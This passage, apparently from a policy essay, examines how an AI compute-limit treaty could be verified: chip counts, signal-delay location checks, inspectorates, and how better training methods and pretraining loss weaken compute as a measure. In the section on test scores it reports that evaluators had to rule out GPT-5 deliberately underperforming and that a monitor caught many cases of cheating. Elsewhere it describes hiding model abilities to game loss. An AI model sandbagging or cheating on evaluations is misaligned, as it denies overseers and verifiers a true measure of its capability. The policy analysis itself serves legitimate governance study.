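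Small hidden clusters might be less useful than these figures suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a violator with a small secret data centre would prefer to do its research there and its large-scale training on monitored chips, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods. This is plausible for a government that wants the most advanced model it can get, but one that only wants to train a model with somewhat more than 10²⁴ FLOP could do all its research and training in secret.

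### Counting chips on site

Of the methods for checking a chip count, only the simplest are in regular use.

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visiting a site and checking serial numbers | In use for export controls |
| Watching a site through cameras | In use in nuclear inspections, adaptable to data centres |
| Asking owners to hand in randomly chosen chips | Untested |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delay | Basic prototype; Nvidia is developing a version |
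| Checking declared work by repeating part of it | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Recording all data entering and leaving a site | Research proposal |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Needs years of development |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical counts immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none left. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure in which the company first supplies its chips' serial numbers and a plan of the racks, and inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list. If 100 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to look for about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one was missing.

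Inspectors often lack a good list of the chips at a site. American export records show what companies have shipped over the years, which can differ from what is there now. Only data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventories and report twice a year. The MIRI draft would require a register of every covered cluster within 120 days of the treaty's start, and 14 days' notice before any transfer.

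A matching serial number doesn't prove that a chip is real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already gone. The indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key that its maker built in.

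They also propose having owners bring chips to the inspectors. An owner would receive a few randomly chosen serial numbers and have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. No foreigner would need to enter the data centre, which makes the method attractive where secrecy is the main obstacle. The method is a good test of whether chips have left the country, but it can't reliably show whether they are in the declared building, because an owner could fetch them from a secret site two hours away.

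### Checking location from a distance

A chip can also show where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means that the chip must be close:

greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away and can't be in China.

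A slow answer proves very little, because the owner can always add a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls the evidence one-sided, meaning that it can place a chip near a trusted server but can't show that the chip is absent from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also use unusually direct cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming that signals travel at the highest physically possible speed instead of the usual speed of internet traffic, but this enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. The bigger danger is theft of the chip's secret key, since another device could then answer in its place.

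Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the software version as feasible in the near term but finds that versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. That protection matters more for a treaty than for catching smugglers, because a government has far more means of breaking into a chip than a smuggling ring does.

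The American chip industry disagrees about how ready chip-tracking technology is. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster it could meet them. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system, so it is hard to accept that the requirements are infeasible, though it is fair to call them untested.

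In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among signal-based checks, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it asks only for "periodic" inspections, so owners could predict a visit and move chips before it. New START used short-notice inspections to prevent this.

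Location checks work only for chips that are switched on and connected, so a chip in a warehouse or a secret data centre stays silent. A treaty could make silence count against the owner:

> A registered chip that has not answered for 30 days counts as missing until inspectors have seen it.

This would help only with chips already on the register, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also includes monitoring of the factories to catch chips that were never registered.

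### Checking what the chips did

If the treaty attributes compute by actual use, inspectors have to check what the chips do as well as how many there are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking this where the data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would record a timestamped hash of all data going in or out. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which nobody can feasibly use to reconstruct the original. If the owner later had to prove what its chips had done, it would show that the declared work matched the recorded hashes. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared data centres, so it can support an attribution rule but can't replace the chip count.

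*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified in 2025 but probably could be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to start with a cruder rule, such as counting every chip as if it ran at peak use, and could allow deductions as it became possible to check them.

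### The Uppsala inspection proposal

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same Uppsala treaty data as the verification index to design an inspectorate for AI. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports, cloud services and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites when something looked wrong or a government asked, and would also make routine visits to the largest sites.

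Its most original feature is a challenge inspection that would start automatically when the data showed an anomaly. Governments have tended not to request such inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally, and with an automatic trigger no one would have to make the accusation.

The proposed treaty would have many members and be run by a new international organisation. But in the Uppsala data, bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, so an agreement mainly between the United States and China would probably use those countries' inspectors. Staffing would be difficult in either case, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspections might need such engineers to judge whether a log is genuine, though not to read serial numbers.

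Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how large an anomaly should trigger an inspection. The power data could not support a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents lost from the register, though that would be a natural choice. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 100 chips account for about 1 percent of the electricity, and a week of hot weather could change the electricity used for cooling by more than that.

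## Keeping an AI count tied to real capability

An inspectorate could account for every chip and still misjudge what the chips can produce, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. START's count also became less accurate over time, and by 2009 it attributed about 2.7 times as many warheads to the United States as the country had deployed. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a limit on training compute would be off by more than that within its first year. The error would also be more dangerous than START's, because the count would understate real capability.

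How much drift between the count and real capability a treaty can tolerate depends on its purpose. If two countries mainly want to keep level with each other, better training methods do little harm as long as both have them, because each gets a better model for its 10²⁵ FLOP and the balance hardly changes. But if the countries want to stop anyone from building a model above some level of danger, which is the aim of MIRI's draft treaty, shared progress defeats the limit, because both will reach that level while their counts stay the same.

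### How fast the compute requirement falls

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

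This is a weak guide to the most advanced models. None of the models used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP in training, a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, and the tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also used only public methods and data, so the leading companies may well have improved faster.

Whatever the true rate, the arithmetic is simple. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit that keeps capability constant after t years is

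equivalent limit = original limit ÷ gᵗ

If g were 3, for example, a 10²⁵ FLOP run two years later would achieve what originally took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To hold capability at its original level, the parties would have to lower a 10²⁵ FLOP limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit equivalent to 10²⁵ after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²³ |
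| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

The last column is the least reliable, because an improvement that helps a large model may not help one a hundred times smaller.

At these rates, better methods soon distort the count more than other errors do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the change outweighs the European Commission's 30 percent tolerance for estimates in about three months. If it falls 1.9-fold, that takes about five months. MIRI's draft bans training above a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. At the threefold rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained within that limit after one year. After a little over five years, it would take less than 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows without permission. At the 1.9-fold rate, reaching that level would take about nine years.

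Lowering the limit solves this on paper but makes the inspectors' job harder. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to notice the loss of about 100 H100-equivalents, the "significant quantity" for that limit. If the limit fell threefold each year, that quantity would drop to 11 after two years, fewer than the 16 that the draft exempts from monitoring altogether. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity would start at 10,000 chips but fall to about 120 after four years.

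### Gains after the first stage of training

Developers also improve models after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability, while o3 scored 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

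A treaty that counts all training would count the compute used for that reinforcement learning, but not the compute used at inference. Models like o3 can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which often improves their answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 200 times as much, but the model's training total is the same in both cases.

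It is hard to say how much each change contributed. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in capabilities to the few months when companies began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning. Companies also sped up at different times. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, a capability index for the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a similar break only in late 2025. If this is right, a country or company can fall well behind or jump ahead of the average rate for a year at a time, which is a problem for any treaty that assumes a steady decline.

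Distillation also weakens the link between counted compute and capability. In the earlier example, the student model counted as 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the European rule, while its teacher had taken 23 times as much. How much of the teacher's ability a student gains with that compute varies, and no general figure exists. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, reportedly for under $6 million. They cite no evidence for the claim about outputs, but the case shows why a rule that ignores the source of training data would worry the country with the better models.

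### Pretraining loss as a unit

If compute is a poor measure of what training achieves, a treaty could try to measure the result directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use that measure to set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The proposal is part of a wider discussion among AI companies about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive lists speed limits among his principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

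Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. For each token, testers look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then calculate

loss = average of −ln p

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the loss to 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

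OpenAI published the loss that 13 of its models had when tested on its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that the compute needed for a given model is falling seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and a compute limit would have restrained that part. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it solved the problem it could apply two years of research and a lot of unused computing power at once. This explanation fits the dates, but it combines better methods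 with more compute, and the published losses cannot separate the two. If it is correct, the steep rate may not last, but years of improvement could still arrive in a few months while a treaty is in force.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports his concern and expresses doubt about it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. It also notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and from reasoning.

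The main problem with loss as a counted quantity is that it can fail to track real capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. According to a summary on the Japanese site oaoage, some of his figures show loss ranking models in the wrong order.

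| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, so it would use up the most of any allowance based on loss, although o3 is more capable by 12 points. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common test set would fix that, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

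In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He estimated how the scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models on a capability index depended on loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a cap on loss would at most have halved progress. The estimate is uncertain, with progress under the cap ranging from 35 to 75 percent of the normal rate, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Under a real cap, companies would put more effort into everything the cap left out, so progress might well be faster than estimated.

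Loss is also easy to inflate. Suppose a developer trained a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so −ln p would be infinite for those tokens and the average loss would be infinite too, even though the model could be excellent in every other respect. Larsen and colleagues use this example to argue that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to switch to a training method that does not aim at predicting the next token, and end up with a worse loss.

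A limit on compute would let loss keep falling as methods improved. But a compute limit can include reinforcement learning, and a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, whereas the loss is only certain afterwards. Loss therefore looks more useful for checking how far compute has drifted from capability than for replacing compute as the treaty limit.

### Why test scores make poor counted items

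Tests of what a finished model can do come closest to measuring what governments fear, but results for the same model can vary widely depending on how many attempts testers allow and what tools they provide. Epoch AI found no speed-up in AI progress on a programming test called WeirdML V2, although its other measures showed one. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may be why the newer methods helped less there. A negotiator who wanted to show that AI was advancing slowly could choose that test and report its result accurately.

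A model may also perform below its ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), another AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and helped establish that this was unlikely, though it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave the evaluators further confidence. Cheating raises a score and underperformance lowers it, so a single score can be too high or too low. In a treaty, the checklist answers would come from the party with the most to gain from a low score.

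Access to a company doesn't guarantee a clear measure of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR examined this question at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Rival governments would have to agree on a number that even cooperative experts with inside access could not determine clearly, and one side would not want to show the other its reasons.

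Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast the difficulty of measuring AI with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI evaluators must also consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a problem that inspectors don't face when they count the reentry vehicles on a missile.

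A high score is much better evidence than a low one, provided the model did not cheat. If a model designs a working cyberattack, it can design cyberattacks, but if it fails, the testers may just have asked badly. A treaty could use this asymmetry:

A model that reaches the agreed score counts as above the limit, however little compute it took. A model that scores lower can still count as above the limit.

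### Ways to update the limit

The simplest remedy for drift is a schedule that lowers the treaty's limit automatically, for example to a third of the previous figure every year. Developers would know the limits in advance, and nobody would have to be persuaded to approve each cut, but the negotiators would have to guess how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall. If they assume it falls threefold a year and it actually falls 1.9-fold, after two years the treaty allows only 40 percent of the effective compute it did at the start, and governments will have given up more than they agreed to. If it falls tenfold a year, the treaty allows 11 times as much as at the start.

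A schedule also needs a rule for models that were legal when their developers trained them. The easiest rule is to judge each run by the limit in force on the day it began, as long as developers cannot start a dozen runs on the last day of the year and finish them later.

A joint commission with power to amend the limit could correct a bad guess, but New START's commission needed both sides' agreement. Under the same rule, any country that gained from the drift could block a change. Evidence would also be hard to obtain, because a country might have to reveal its methods to prove that a given model now takes a third of the compute. The country with the best methods has good reason to say nothing, and public estimates like Patel and Han's would tend to lag behind what the leading laboratories know.

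Daley wants AI verification to work in short cycles that the parties can revise, with scientists from both sides testing methods before governments commit to positions. He notes that the expert group behind the nuclear test ban's monitoring system spent two decades on similar work. He also expects treaty opponents to exploit honest technical doubts, including about when better training methods make a compute threshold obsolete. If the parties negotiated the limit every year, opponents could use those doubts each time.

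The two remedies work better together than apart, because the schedule determines what happens when the commission cannot agree:

> The limit falls to one third of its previous level every 12 months unless both parties agree on a different figure.

A country that wants a fixed limit to drift away from real capability only has to refuse to discuss changing it, whereas under this clause it has to persuade the other side. The European Union faces a different choice with its own threshold, which tens of models may soon exceed. That is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, but if it is meant to mark a level of danger, better methods are a reason to lower it.

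Another drawback of a falling limit is that researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. After two years at the threefold rate, a country that left the treaty and trained at the original 10²⁵ FLOP would immediately get the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵. This is the AI version of breakout, except that inspectors have no stored warheads to look for. Larsen and colleagues worry that such unused progress could also leak or be stolen. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods, though that is much harder to define or inspect than a training run. They think a pacing limit is worth having even without the research limit, because almost every way of slowing AI down builds up some unused potential and the delay is valuable in itself.

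The scoring clause above would act as a second trigger, catching small models that are unexpectedly capable. But testers can only apply it once a model exists, and by then somebody may have copied it. The clause is therefore better suited to a duty to stop using or distributing a model than to a ban on training one.

A treaty could also limit inference capacity, to cover the gains from reasoning. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice could produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the 100-billion-parameter model, enough to run 40 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Ten thousand such chips could run 400,000 copies, and a cap of 1,000 chips per model would reduce that to 40,000. Memory would usually keep the real numbers lower.

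Such a cap would restrain a government that wanted to run a huge number of AI copies as researchers or hackers. It would do little to limit a single copy reasoning for a week about one hard problem, because that uses a tiny part of the capacity. It would also heavily burden companies that serve ordinary customers, and it would become looser as smaller models learned to do the same work. A limit on total chips at least covers both inference and training, so no one has to find out which a chip is being used for.

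### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Some critics think no way of updating the limit would help. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, like industry, in which countries compete over chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. The same model can help with a legal brief and then with a fraud, without any change that an inspector could list. Dodge and Hochberg note that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument.

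AI models have both harmless and harmful uses, but a limit on training runs applies whatever the model is for, so inspectors would not have to tell a legal brief from a fraud. Enriched uranium also has peaceful uses, and the IAEA counts it anyway. However, a country that accepts limits on bomb material gives up little that its economy needs, while a limit on AI training would hold back medicine and business along with weapons. That makes an agreement less attractive and cheating more rewarding. In their survey of weapon technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements where military and civilian uses were this hard to separate.

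Dodge and Hochberg also say that none of the things countries compete over, from chip time to engineering talent, lends itself to inspections or ceilings. This is obviously right for talent, but for chips it is hard to reconcile with their own proposal that the United States deny China advanced chips and cloud access. American officials can enforce that only if they can rate chips and find out where they go. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak, and mention a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

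Supporters of export controls would argue that these controls do not need China's consent. They expect China to break any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it, and a better counting rule would not change their minds. But their objection is about China's compliance, so it would apply to a treaty on other weapons, such as tanks, as well.

Their case would be stronger if it rested on the rate of change. A warhead that counted as one under START in 1991 was about as destructive in 2009. Better guidance could make a missile more accurate, but new software could not double the yield of a warhead already in its silo. An AI model can become more capable after its developer has declared it, and next year's model can do more with the same compute. Fujimoto and Benz add that the technology may have moved on before negotiations finish. At the threefold rate, two years of talks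 would make a limit nine times looser by the time it took effect.

This rules out a permanent number but not counting itself, since the parties could date the number and start the schedule from that date. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for plutonium since the 1970s and can still largely defend it. An AI limit of the same age would be meaningless, so the parties would have to accept a treaty whose central figure was always provisional.

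Daley makes a more modest claim about compute, which is easier to defend. He calls it "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", and his example is an agreement to declare and monitor large runs without capping them. He also separates problems that critics tend to conflate. A secret cluster is a failure of detection, and a run divided among several companies is a failure of accounting. Inspectors can work on both, but better training methods let a developer produce the model that worried the negotiators in a run that complies with every clause.

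The newest models will probably go on needing very large sites, so compute should remain a fair sign that somebody is trying to advance the frontier. It quickly becomes a less reliable sign of a fixed level of danger, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. Suppose a model of some worrying kind takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, or 10,000 H100s for nine and a half months. At the threefold rate, 1,100 chips could do the job in the same time after two years, and about 120 after four. Those 120 would nearly fit in a shipping container. A government with 10,000 chips could by then finish the whole run in less than four days, before most inspection teams had arrived.
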